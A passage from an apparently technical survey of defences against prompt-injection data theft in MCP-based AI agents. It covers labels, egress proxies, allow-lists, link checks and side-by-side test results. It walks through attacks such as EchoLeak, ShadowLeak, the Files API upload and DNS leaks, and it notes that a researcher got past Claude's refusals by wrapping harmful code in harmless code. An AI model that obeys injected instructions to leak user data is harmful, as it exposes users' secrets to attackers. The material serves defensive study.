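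On AgentDojo, basic information-flow control cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Prudentia, a later version of FIDES, gives the planner information about the labels and rules so that it can avoid violations. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

Part of the improvement comes from asking the user to approve data instead of individual tool calls. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once, and the agent can carry out all ten without asking again. But if the user misses an instruction hidden in the email, the agent treats that instruction as trusted too. The study measured approvals only on harmless tasks and assumed that the user would grant them, so it does not show how often people would endorse a malicious email. Anthropic's experiment, in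 which testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, gives little reason for confidence that they would refuse.

Labels can at least make approval prompts more specific. Microsoft's example policy for a chat tool compares the message's permitted readers with the channel's members, and its approval prompt lists the people who would gain access. Users can judge that list more easily than a tool name and a block of arguments.

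### What an MCP deployment must add

Ordinary MCP servers return results without labels, and SEP-1913, which would standardise some labels, is still a draft. An organisation that wants information-flow control today has to add labels to results, set a rule for each tool, and use a host that carries the labels from each result into later calls.

Microsoft and GitHub have built a prototype that puts the labels in MCP's general metadata field. With an optional setting, GitHub's MCP server labels material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private repositories as private and trusted. In the Pacman attack, the context would have become both untrusted and private, so the policy would have blocked the public pull request. The policy does not interrupt work that stays within public repositories or within private ones.

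These labels are approximate. If an employee pastes a stranger's email into a private issue, the server labels it trusted. The matching feature in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, is also experimental. It keeps one label for the whole context and does not yet support other MCP servers.

Microsoft offers an open-source gateway that adds labels for servers that lack them. The gateway requires a description of each tool's output, a function that works out the labels, and a policy. It takes less work to infer labels from what is already known about a tool, treating results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private.

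Labelling whole tools takes even less work. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a gateway that gives each tool a high or low secrecy level and tracks the session's level. SAMOS stops the Pacman attack when the agent tries to read a private repository after reading a public issue. But it would also stop the software company's agent from checking a public bug report against private code, even if the agent never published anything. The thesis reports no measurements of speed or completed tasks.

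Data tracking can fail when a source of secrets is not labelled. *MCPHunt* (2026) tested a guard that tracked secrets across MCP tools, using one model. The guard stopped leaks in eight of nine categories. In the ninth, where data moved from a browser to local storage, secrets still leaked in 46.2% of cases because the guard did not treat fetched web pages as a source of secrets. The researchers withdrew earlier claims that the guard worked consistently across models and did not reduce task completion.

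FIDES is available as an experimental part of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, but two Microsoft sources disagree on the framework's default for results from unlabelled tools. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that the framework treats them as trusted and public, whereas the documentation gives the default as untrusted and public. The documentation describes its default as failing closed, but only the "untrusted" label is restrictive. Under either default, if a developer forgets to label a mailbox tool, a rule that checks only secrecy will let the agent post private emails in public. A default of "private" would be safer against data theft.

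Deployments that use FIDES still need to pin tool descriptions. FIDES treats these descriptions as trusted and shows them to the planner, so a poisoned description would reach the one model that can call tools.

### Servers that remember earlier calls

FIDES and CaMeL also trust the tools' code. They label a result mainly based on the tool and the current call, so the labels can be wrong if the server has kept data from an earlier call.

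Aun and colleagues demonstrated this with CaMeL's own interpreter. A tool received the body of a private email in one call and returned the same text in a second call. CaMeL labelled the returned text public and allowed the agent to send it to an untrusted recipient. When the agent tried to send the email directly, CaMeL blocked it. The attack worked only because the test configuration listed the tool as having no side effects, which CaMeL does not verify.

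Their defence, germline execution, prevents a server from retaining user data between calls. It keeps a copy of the server's program that has never held user data. For each call, it starts a duplicate of that copy, gives it only the data that the destination is allowed to receive, and deletes it afterwards. If two destinations are allowed to receive different data, each gets its own duplicate.

The researchers ran 153 attacks using malicious tools they had written. Data leaked in 108 runs when they relied on labels for each call, and in 51 when they also restricted the files and network addresses the tools could reach. They detected no leaks with germline execution.

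It adds a modest delay. On four official MCP servers, the median time per call rose from 1.2–18.4 milliseconds to 39.0–110.3 milliseconds, and the servers' output was unchanged apart from clock readings. A typical task with a language model took 2.04 seconds, compared with 1.81 to 1.97 seconds under the other defences. Simpler checks can be faster. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a controller called HCP added about 0.3 milliseconds to an MCP file copy that normally took 2.3 milliseconds.

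Germline execution cannot duplicate a server that runs on someone else's computer, so the host has to treat that server's replies as if they might contain the most secret data the server is allowed to receive. In Aun and colleagues' test, this rule stopped a malicious remote tool from leaking data. It also blocked three public posts that used a harmless remote tool, while ordinary labels blocked one.

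## Controlling where data can go

CaMeL and FIDES check labels when a tool call is about to run, but data can also leave when a chat window loads an image or a program looks up a domain name. Egress controls restrict the channels that could carry data out, and they work the same way whether or not an attacker has deceived the model. Willison (2026) considers the ability to send data out generally the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove, but it is difficult to find every channel.

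### The ways out of a deployment

A network filter inspects connections leaving a computer or a company's network. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so unless the filter decrypts it, the filter gets the site's name but not the full address or the content. A filter at the edge of a company's network would have the following to work with:

| Exit | Example | What reaches the filter |
|---|---|---|
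| Web request from the user's machine | A tool fetches an address that contains private text | The site's name |
| Web request from the AI provider's servers | A cloud research agent fetches the same address | Nothing |
| Post or file in a shared service | The model opens a pull request on a public repository | The name of a service the company uses |
| Arguments sent to a malicious server | The model enters a password as the location in a weather tool | The server's name if it is remote; if it is local, nothing until it makes a connection of its own |
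| Image or link that a client loads | A chat window displays an image whose address contains private text | The site's name, if the client runs on the company's network |
| MCP Apps page | A script sends out what an interactive panel displays | The site's name |
| Name lookup | A command looks up a site whose name contains the secret | The full name, if the filter also checks lookups |

Requests from a provider's servers are easy to overlook. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that researchers reported in June 2025. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent search the user's Gmail and visit the attacker's site, with the results included in the web address. The request came from the research service, so monitoring by the user's company might not have recorded it. OpenAI fixed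 the problem in early August. The Cloud Security Alliance warns of a similar gap in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. Its web search and web fetch features bypass its network controls, so an administrator has to restrict them separately.

Messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack may fetch a preview of any link in an agent's reply, even if the user doesn't click it. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that this can send out any private data in the link's URL as soon as the agent replies.

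DNS lookups can leak data even if a firewall blocks the connection that follows. Before connecting to a site, a program queries a name server for the site's IP address, and the query eventually reaches a server chosen by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive any text that the program puts in front of the domain name. A full name can have up to 253 characters, which is more than enough for an encoded password.

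The security researcher Johann Rehberger found that data could leave Amazon's coding assistant this way. According to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, the assistant asked for approval before most commands. It ran `ping` and `dig`, which both look up domain names, without asking because its software classed them as read-only. Neither command changes anything on the user's machine, and the same is true of the web-fetch tool that an honest developer marks as read-only.

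### Sending all traffic through a proxy

A destination allow-list works only if the data has no way around it. The usual arrangement is to run the agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only network connection leads to a proxy. The proxy makes outside connections on the tools' behalf:

1. A tool asks the proxy to connect it to a site.
2. The proxy compares the site's name with the list.
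3. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up its numerical address and makes the connection.
4. If not, the proxy refuses and records the attempt.

The proxy looks up only approved domain names, and the tools don't need a DNS server of their own. If the sandbox also blocks direct DNS lookups, this prevents data theft through DNS queries, the route that Rehberger found.

A locally run MCP server is an ordinary program, often with the user's full access to files and the network. Setting a proxy in the host doesn't control it, because a malicious server can ignore the setting and connect directly. The operating system has to enforce the restriction. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic sandboxes Claude Code with Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux, while Cowork uses a full virtual machine. Operators have to make sure that local MCP servers also run inside a sandbox or virtual machine.

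Each server should also have its own list of allowed destinations. A weather server only needs to reach one weather service. If it shares a list with the GitHub server, it can also send data to GitHub, which adds a route for data theft without benefiting the user.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a link to a trusted site can immediately redirect the visitor elsewhere. If software checks only the first address, the redirect can send private text to an attacker. With a proxy, the redirected request is a new connection, which the proxy checks and refuses. But some approved sites will fetch another address themselves and return the result. Those requests start from the site's own servers, so they don't pass through the proxy.

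An allow-list suits an agent with a fixed job better than one that browses for a user. OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted sites partly because people visit too many different sites and would learn to click through frequent warnings.

### EchoLeak and images that load themselves

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) used an approved site to pass data on in this way. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, and did not involve MCP. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from the disclosure by Aim Security, whose researchers found it:

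1. The attacker emailed an employee. The instructions read like a business request to the recipient, and Microsoft's injection classifier missed them.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot followed the email and put private data into the address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's software removed ordinary outside links from answers but missed a less common format that lists the address separately.
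4. The chat window tried to load the image automatically. A content security policy (a list of sites from which a page may load material, which the browser enforces) would have blocked the attacker's site. The image address therefore pointed to a Microsoft Teams preview service, which was on the list and would fetch any address given to it.

The employee did not have to click anything. Each defence covered one step and had its own gap. A company proxy that allowed Teams would have let the final request through.

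Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025, Microsoft deployed its fix in May, and the details became public in June. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that the affected product was in commercial use.

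A proxy that decrypts traffic could allow Teams but block its preview service. A host can also stop loading remote images, which prevents leaks through image requests but means answers can't show those images. It has to do this everywhere the agent's output appears. In May 2026, Willison described a leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let the agent email the user's own inbox without approval. These emails could leak data because they could contain external images that loaded when the user opened the message. The leaked data could include OneDrive links that let the attacker download files without logging in.

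### When the attacker also uses the approved site

Some approved sites will store data for anyone. Willison's collection of exfiltration attacks includes three lists that failed for different reasons:

- Superhuman, an email application, allowed images from `docs.google.com`. Google Forms runs on the same domain and records answers contained in a web address, so an "image" request could submit the user's emails to the attacker's form.
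- Google's coding tool Antigravity allowed `webhook.site` by default. That site exists to let people record the requests they receive.
- Salesforce still listed a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and received customer data from the company's agent.

Removing the last two entries solves the problem. Google's domain is harder because a company may need it for documents.

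Rehberger found the same problem in an allowlist entry that Anthropic could hardly remove, the one for its own programming interface (API). In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* described an attack on Claude's code interpreter, a sandbox in which the model runs programs. The default network setting, "Package managers only", allowed access to a short list of sites for installing software. The list also contained `api.anthropic.com`, which includes the Files API, a service for uploading files to an Anthropic account.

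1. The user asked Claude to analyse a document containing the attacker's instructions.
2. Claude retrieved the user's latest conversation through its memory feature and saved it to a file in the sandbox.
3. Claude ran code that uploaded the file to Anthropic using the attacker's access key.
4. The file appeared in the attacker's account.

The connection passed the network check because it went to an approved site. An attacker could make several uploads of up to 30 megabytes each. The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused it repeatedly, especially when the access key was visible in the instructions. Rehberger eventually got it working again by surrounding the harmful code with harmless code.

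Rehberger reported the attack on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour, treating it as a model safety issue outside the scope of its security programme. Five days later, the company confirmed that such reports were in scope and attributed the closure to a process error. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that Claude could be tricked into sending data out, and had advised users to watch it and stop it if it did anything unexpected. Users could still reasonably have assumed that a setting for package managers was safe.

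In January 2026, PromptArmor used the same route to get data out of Claude Cowork. It hid the instructions in a document offered as a "skill", a set of directions for a certain kind of task. According to Forkast, Anthropic later acknowledged that allowing access to its own interface had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

### Binding traffic to the user's account

Rehberger suggested restricting the sandbox to the logged-in user's account. InfoQ (2026) describes a version of this that Anthropic built for Cowork. The virtual machine receives a session token, and a proxy inside the machine forwards requests to Anthropic's interface only if they carry that token, so an upload with the attacker's key fails even though the destination is approved. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the sandbox's behalf, which might otherwise have opened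 a route like the one in EchoLeak.

The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to check the token. It also runs in the same virtual machine as the agent's code, so the protection works only if that code cannot bypass or replace it.

Account binding works only if the theft requires somebody else's credential. In the Pacman case, the model opened the public pull request with the owner's GitHub access, so a proxy that checked only the account would have allowed it. Binding would not help much with Google Forms either, because a form can collect answers from people who have no connection to its owner. For these services, the proxy also needs rules about what a request does and who can read the result. An organisation has to write these rules for each service and update them when the service changes.

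Restricting the type of request is simpler but less effective. Codex lets developers limit the sites it can reach and the HTTP methods it can use, as OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) shows. Permitting only GET, the method normally used for reading pages, would block an upload to the Files API, but it would not have stopped the Superhuman leak, which used a GET request to submit the form.

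According to Anthropic, containment has produced many of the most surprising failures in its agent security work. Some data can be protected more strongly by keeping it out of the sandbox entirely. A proxy can hold a password or access key and add it to approved requests, so the credential can't leak from the sandbox. This doesn't protect the contents of documents the agent works on, because the agent has to read them.

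### An exit through the configuration

Amazon's Kiro, a code editor with a built-in agent, could leak data without the agent making any network request. The security company Mindgard found the flaw and reported it to Amazon on 11 December 2025, according to the timeline in its *Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Filename Prompt Injection*. The Hacker News published the details on 27 August 2026 in *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026), quoting Mindgard's report. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, credits Aaron Portnoy with the discovery and records that the malicious instructions were in a directory name.

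1. A developer opened the attacker's project through its workspace file and sent the agent any message.
2. The directory's name reached the model, which followed the instructions and read private files.
3. The agent wrote the private data into the editor's configuration.
4. Kiro Powers, a feature for installing bundles of MCP settings and instructions, used the changed configuration to fetch its registry. That request took the data to the attacker's site.

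The agent only read and wrote local files, and the editor made the web request later, so a monitor looking for suspicious requests from the agent would have found none. Marking a project as untrusted did not prevent the leak, which Mindgard reproduced in both trusted and untrusted workspaces.

Amazon fixed the flaw in an update on 15 January 2026. Mindgard had demonstrated it on version 0.7.45 for Windows, and version 0.8.140 contains the fix, so by the time of the August disclosure the flaw affected only people running old versions.

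Another Kiro flaw, fixed in June 2026, allowed hidden instructions on a web page to make the agent rewrite the configuration file that lists the MCP servers Kiro runs, which an attacker could use to execute commands. A host should therefore stop the agent from changing its own settings, or require approval for each change in a window outside the model's control. Systems that track secrecy labels should treat a settings file as a possible destination, because another program may later send out what the agent writes there.

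A proxy could have blocked the request to the attacker's site, but only if it covered the whole editor and not just the agent's commands.

### MCP Apps pages

MCP Apps raises a similar problem, because its interactive panels can make network requests after the tool call has finished. The host runs each panel in a sandboxed frame, which by default keeps the panel's scripts away from the rest of the application. However, the panel may need to load data from outside.

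The server declares the sites its panel needs. Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* documents separate lists, including `connectDomains` for sending and receiving data and `resourceDomains` for scripts, images and fonts. The host turns these lists into a content security policy, which the browser component enforces.

This protects well against a stranger who plants a script in an honest server's panel. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that such a script could collect whatever the panel displays and send it to the attacker. If the host enforces the declared lists and the attacker's site is not on them, the browser should block the script's request. The script could still send data to a declared site that accepts it from anyone, or show the user a fake login form.

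Model Context Protocol's *Interface McpUiResourceCsp* makes the server responsible for declaring the permitted sites and the host responsible for enforcing the declaration. The declaration offers little protection against a malicious server, because the server can list its own site. An organisation that wants to control where data can go needs a host that permits only sites on both the declaration and the organisation's own allow-list.

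A network filter can block a panel's connection to an unapproved site. If the site is approved, the filter cannot distinguish a script written by the panel's developer from one written by an attacker. Kale's warning that network tools cannot detect these attacks is therefore partly right.

### Inspecting the data on its way out

If a destination has to stay open, a scanner can check what the agent sends there. It can look for known formats, since many access keys start with a fixed series of characters. It can also compare the outgoing text with a list of the organisation's secrets, or flag long strings that look random. GitHub's credential scan runs at this stage. Ordinary private information, such as a salary, has no distinctive format, so a scanner would need a copy of it or a model that can judge its meaning to detect it.

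Encoding makes all of these methods less reliable. A model can convert a secret to Base64 or replace each letter with another before sending it. The output no longer contains the original text, but the attacker can easily recover it. A scanner can undo common encodings, but it cannot try every one, and blocking all encoded text would also block ordinary images and attachments.

Some encodings also hide the data from the user. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a phishing email made the assistant search the inbox and put what it found into a link as invisible characters. The user saw a normal link, and clicking it sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024.

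Splitting the data across several requests is harder to counter. Suppose an attacker has 36 ordinary web pages, one for each letter and digit. A hijacked agent can spell out a name by visiting the pages for the name's letters in order. Each address is fixed in advance and contains nothing secret, so a scanner that inspects requests one at a time will find no stolen data.

If there are *k* pages to choose from, each visit can leak up to log₂ *k* bits. With 36 pages, that is about 5.2 bits, so leaking the random 16-character password from the earlier example (about 105 bits) would take 21 visits. A rate limit would do little to protect a short secret, such as a surname or the news of a merger.

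### Checking the whole address

OpenAI's link check works without having to recognise private data. Before ChatGPT automatically loads an address, the software checks whether OpenAI's web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. If it has, ChatGPT can load the address. If not, ChatGPT looks for another source or shows the user a warning before opening the link. An address that the model has just composed from a user's private data will almost certainly be missing from the crawler's index, whatever encoding the model used.

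The check doesn't affect most browsing, but it interrupts visits to new or unlisted pages. OpenAI applies the same protection to searches in Deep Research and navigation in its Atlas browser. If a request would send conversation data to a third party, the software either blocks the request or shows the user the data. Users can judge a warning more easily when it shows the data rather than only an address, although they may not recognize a secret that has been encoded.

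An attacker can get around the check by splitting the data among pages that the crawler has already indexed. OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper, as Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports. Rehberger suggests stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would prevent it from spelling a word with a repeated letter. An attacker could still get around this rule by preparing a separate set of pages for each position in the word. A 16-character password with 94 possible characters in each position would require 16 × 94 = 1,504 indexed pages but only 16 visits.

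Anthropic uses a different rule for Claude's web-fetch tool. Claude can open an address only if the user typed it or the companion search tool returned it. The tool originally also accepted links found in pages it had fetched. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had exploited this with a site whose pages linked to one another letter by letter. Claude followed the links and revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages. This blocks the method Paul used, but it also prevents Claude from browsing a website link by link.

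MCP hosts that copy this rule need to decide which addresses count as coming from the user. At its release in September 2025, the developer version of Anthropic's tool also accepted addresses from messages and from the results of tools run by the developer's application. If one of those results is an email from a stranger, any address in that email is permitted. The model still cannot add private text to an address, but it could spell out a secret by choosing which addresses to fetch from a list the stranger supplied.

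### What Lockdown Mode switches off

OpenAI also offers an optional setting that closes whole exits instead of checking individual addresses. It introduced Lockdown Mode for large organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the restrictions:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, which may be missing or out of date |
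| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not display them or retrieve them from the web |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Code created in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | No network access |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off; users can still upload files |
| Apps on personal and small-business accounts | No live access or changes where these conflict with the protections |
| Apps and MCP servers in managed workspaces | The administrator decides |
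| Codex | Network access unchanged |

Reading a stored copy sends no live request to the website, so an attacker can't learn anything from the order in which an agent reads pages. This prevents the leak that the link check misses when data is split across several page requests. Injected text can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong.

In MCP deployments, the most important setting is the administrator's choice of which apps and actions to enable. Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every connected app in a managed workspace, and OpenAI warns that enabled apps can still leak data. It advises against enabling any untrusted app, or any action whose results an attacker might see, even in a trusted app. An administrator who followed this advice would not let the GitHub server open pull requests on public repositories, which would have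 stopped the Pacman leak. OpenAI considers reading from a trusted app less likely to leak data. However, another app can send out the private data that was read.

Users can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat if their account allows it. Developers who use Codex have to set its network restrictions separately, even if Lockdown Mode is on for the rest of their account.

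## What side-by-side tests of the controls show

Most of the results so far come from separate tests with different models and attacks, so they don't show which control works best. Two studies from 2026 ran several controls against the same attack and counted how often a secret got out.

### Counting leaks on the network

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, built an agent that automatically fetches any web page the user mentions and adds the page's text to the model's context. The context already contained a secret. The user always asked for a summary of the page, and the page contained an instruction to send the secret to the attacker's server. The researchers, who work at eBay, varied three things:

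- where the instruction was (the page's title, description, body or link text)
- whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects
- whether the instruction asked for the secret in one request or split into four parts

The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, or 480 attack runs in total, using Qwen2.5 7B, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. They recorded the requests that reached the attacker's server rather than judging the model's answers. No requests arrived in 120 further runs with harmless pages, so the injected text must have caused the ones in the attack runs.

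Data leaked in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user was harmless. A safety check that examined only the answers would therefore have missed almost all the leaks.

### Eight defences against one attack

To compare defences, Lan and colleagues used the simplest version of the attack, with the instruction in the page's body and the secret in a single request. They ran it 30 times under each condition:

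| Defence | Runs in which the model tried to send data | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Delimiters around the page's text | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter prompt and delimiters | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allow-list | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "secret" | 23.3% | 0% |
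| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |
| All of these together | 0% | 0% |

The stricter prompt told the model to treat web content as data and never to follow instructions in it, but the model still followed them in two-thirds of runs. Delimiters had no effect on their own. Adding them to the stricter prompt reduced leaks from 20 to 17, which could easily be chance in a test of this size.

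With the allow-list in place, the attack still made the model try to send the secret every time, but the software blocked every attempt and the secret did not leak.

### How much the zeros are worth

The allow-list scored perfectly because it blocks any domain not on it, and the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was not among its four entries. The test confirms that the software enforced the list, but not that an allow-list would stop an attacker who can receive data through an approved site, as Rehberger did with Anthropic's Files API.

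Two of the filters closely matched the test attack. The address filter blocked any web address whose path contained words such as "collect" or "steal", and the paper's sample attack sent its data to a path called "collect". An attacker could avoid this filter by renaming the path. The word filter looked for terms such as "secret" and "api_key", which both appear in the paper's sample key, but many real keys contain neither.

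The filter for random-looking text is harder to interpret. It calculates the Shannon entropy of each value in a web address,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of the value's characters that are character *i*. The filter blocks values longer than 10 characters that score above 4 bits. It acts only after the model has proposed a request, so it should have recorded about as many attempts as the test with no defence, and then blocked some of them. Instead, the model made no attempts in 30 runs.

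Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when such monitoring is active, but nothing in their description of the filter indicates that the model was told about it. The drop in attempts to 23.3% with the word filter is also puzzling. The researchers think the model sometimes encoded or reformatted the secret. A reformatted secret should have passed the filter and reached the attacker's server, but no data did. Some other difference between the runs seems more likely, such as a change to the prompt or to how the software counted attempts. The paper does not give enough detail to tell.

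The entropy filter might not have blocked the secret anyway. The paper's 20-character sample key scores about 3.85 bits, which is below the threshold. Only values longer than 16 characters can trigger the filter, because a 16-character value scores at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The random 16-character password from the earlier examples would therefore always get through.

The model again made no attempts in the last row of the table, where all the defences were switched on, so that result is not evidence that the layers worked well together.

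A test may record a defence that was never active. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, audited their own earlier tests of MCP-style agents and found that the labels for different defences had not changed anything the models received. The software had also repeated requests, so the 10,200 recorded runs contained only 180 distinct ones. A result of zero successful attacks is therefore convincing only with a record of what reached the model, what action the model attempted and which control stopped it.

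### What splitting the secret changed

In half of the 480 runs, the injected text told the model to send the secret in four parts. The attacker's server received at least one request in about 77% of these runs, compared with 99% when the secret went in one piece. The small model had to keep track of the parts over several calls, and it often failed.

The paper emphasises that the share of runs in which the first request contained sensitive data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%, a relative drop of 73%. Lan and colleagues interpret this as making the attack stealthier, because a scanner that looks for a complete secret in one request would miss a four-character fragment.

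The measurements behind this figure are inconsistent. The paper counts a run if any fragment appears in the first *k* requests, so the share of runs counted cannot fall as *k* increases. Yet the reported share for the first three requests is 15.8%, lower than the share for the first request alone. The paper also defines a completion rate, the share of runs in which all four parts arrived, but doesn't report it. The attacker may therefore have recovered the whole secret in far fewer than 77% of the runs.

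Splitting secrets clearly made the attack less reliable. The comparison of defences used only unsplit secrets, so it is unknown whether split ones would have got past the filters. Splitting would not have helped against the allow-list, which blocks fragments as well as whole keys.

### The same request in different words

Lan and colleagues used blunt instructions and a weak model. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested how much the wording of the instructions matters with a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024. Their agent held an invented token and had a policy against sending it anywhere except one trusted host. It read a web page and then chose a single action, which the software recorded but did not carry out. An attack counted as successful only if the agent tried to leak the token after reading the attacker's page but not after reading a clean version.

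The researchers first tried ten kinds of openly worded attack, and GPT-4o did not leak the token in any of 200 trials. They then rewrote one kind so that the token seemed to be a routine part of the user's task, such as a value required by a form. GPT-4o leaked it in 40% of these trials overall, and in every trial with two of the wordings. Four of the five other models they tested also leaked far more often after the rewording. The exception was Mistral 7B, which had already leaked in 26% of trials with the openly worded attacks.

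Removing the confidentiality policy made little difference. GPT-4o still ignored the openly worded attacks, and its leak rate on the reworded ones rose from 31.9% to 38.1%, which is less than the difference between two runs with identical settings. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model followed text that looked like part of the job and ignored text that looked like a foreign command, without checking the request against its policy. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that style affects a model more than labels do.

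Small changes in wording also had large effects. The success rates of five paraphrases of one successful attack ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%. An attacker who tried two at random would succeed at least once 82% of the time, and one who tried three would do so 96% of the time.

Those odds apply only to an attacker who already has a working attack. When Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new pages with different pretexts, all 130 trials failed. Putting some of the same pretexts into a page that had already worked raised the success rate to as much as 60%. A published working attack therefore makes it considerably easier for other attackers to build their own.

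### Recognising the attack or restricting the agent

Rahman and Kim tested several defences against these attacks. The first two rows of the table below compare GPT-4o under a more detailed policy with GPT-4o under the original one. They also tested the filters with GPT-4o, and the rest with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model.

| Control | Leaks without it | Leaks with it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that lists forbidden ways to send the token | 31.9% | 48.8% |
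| The same policy with the words "in any form" | 31.9% | 0% |
| Separate input channel for the page | 21.2% | 38.8% |
| SecAlign training and a separate channel | 21.2% | 32.5% |
| Filter for the exact token, against a mix of mostly encoded leaks | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| Filter that also decodes, against the same leaks | 56.7% | 0% |
| Filter that also decodes, against unfamiliar encodings | 33.3% | 33.3% |
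| Destination allow-list | 21.2% | 0% |
| Planner and reader split | 21.2% | 0% |

The policy worked only when it included the three-word catch-all phrase. Without that phrase, the model leaked the token in 39 of 80 trials, even though the policy still listed specific prohibitions. A policy that depends so heavily on one phrase may fail against an attack its author did not anticipate.

SecAlign training did not close the gap. The results for SecAlign, the separate channel and the unprotected model differ by too little, compared with the normal variation between runs, to rank the three. To check that SecAlign was working, the researchers tried a standard injection, which the ordinary model followed in all 20 trials and the SecAlign model in none. SecAlign's developers trained it on text answers, so a tool-using agent was an unfamiliar setting.

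A dedicated detector did much better. When GPT-4o-mini's only job was to check pages for instructions to disclose, sign, encode or send a secret, it flagged all 80 reworded pages and none of the clean ones. The researchers call this an upper bound because they wrote the detector's prompt with these attacks in mind and did not try to hide the attacks from it. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that an adaptive attacker could lower the detection rate considerably.

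Whether a filter on outgoing data gets a perfect score can depend on which encodings are tested. The simple filter searched for the exact token and missed every encoded version that the model sent. The improved filter reversed several common encodings before searching, and caught every leak that used them. The researchers then tried three encodings it was not built to reverse. The model never leaked the token with two of them, even without a filter. The token got past the filter every time with the third, ROT13 (which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet).

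The allow-list and the split did not depend on recognising an attack. The allow-list blocked every destination except the trusted host, so its result of zero leaks again follows from its definition. In the split, only the planner held the token, so the reader could not leak it. The paper gives inconsistent results for the openly worded attacks, reporting both no leaks in 100 trials and one leak by the planner.

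The security of these two controls comes from their design, so the researchers could learn little about it from the trials. Tests need to measure how often a deployment can use the controls and how much useful work they prevent. The split agent still produced a usable summary of nine out of ten clean pages, but its planner could choose the right action without knowing what the page said. On tasks where the next step depends on the text, CaMeL and FIDES lost much more utility.

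### How close the tests come to real deployments

Both studies placed the secret directly in the model's context, but in the Pacman attack the model first had to fetch the private files, which gave a session rule a chance to stop the attack. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their setup favoured the attacker, although they also used simple attacks that a determined attacker could improve on.

Rahman and Kim's agent took only one step, so it could not try another route after a refusal or split the token across calls. Their results may therefore overstate how well the outgoing filters work against an agent that can keep trying.

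The allow-lists were also unusually short, with four domains in one study and one trusted host in the other. Neither study measured how much legitimate work its allow-list would block. By comparison, *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents under strict security settings, uses a list of 205 domains adapted from the default for the web version of Claude Code. A longer list gives an attacker more approved sites to exploit.

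A commercial product may also have protections that a bare model lacks. Rahman and Kim gave ChatGPT an invented secret, then asked it to summarise some of their reworded pages, which they had put online. ChatGPT did not leak the secret in any of the 48 valid trials, although GPT-4o had followed some of the same attacks up to 100% of the time through OpenAI's API. The true leak rate could still be as high as 7.4%, given the small number of trials.

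The researchers could not determine what protected ChatGPT, which may have used a different model, a filter or a stricter system prompt. The researchers also counted only secrets that appeared in the visible reply and did not connect any outside services. In *Silent Egress*, most leaks left no trace in the reply, so the ChatGPT test did not cover the route that matters most for MCP.

### Newer models and attackers who adapt

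Current models resist stock attacks so well that such attacks no longer distinguish one defence from another. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), published in November, GPT-5.6 Luna resisted all 40 attacks taken from AgentDojo without any added defence. Every defence tested with it therefore also scored a perfect zero. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the attacks to stay on the user's topic, take effect only under a certain condition, and change the content of an action instead of adding a new one:

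| Defence | Rewritten attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 40 | Not compared here |
| Small trained detector | 3 of 40 | 40% |
| Language model that removes injected text | 3 of 40 | 90% |
| CaMeL | 1 of 40 | 27.5% |

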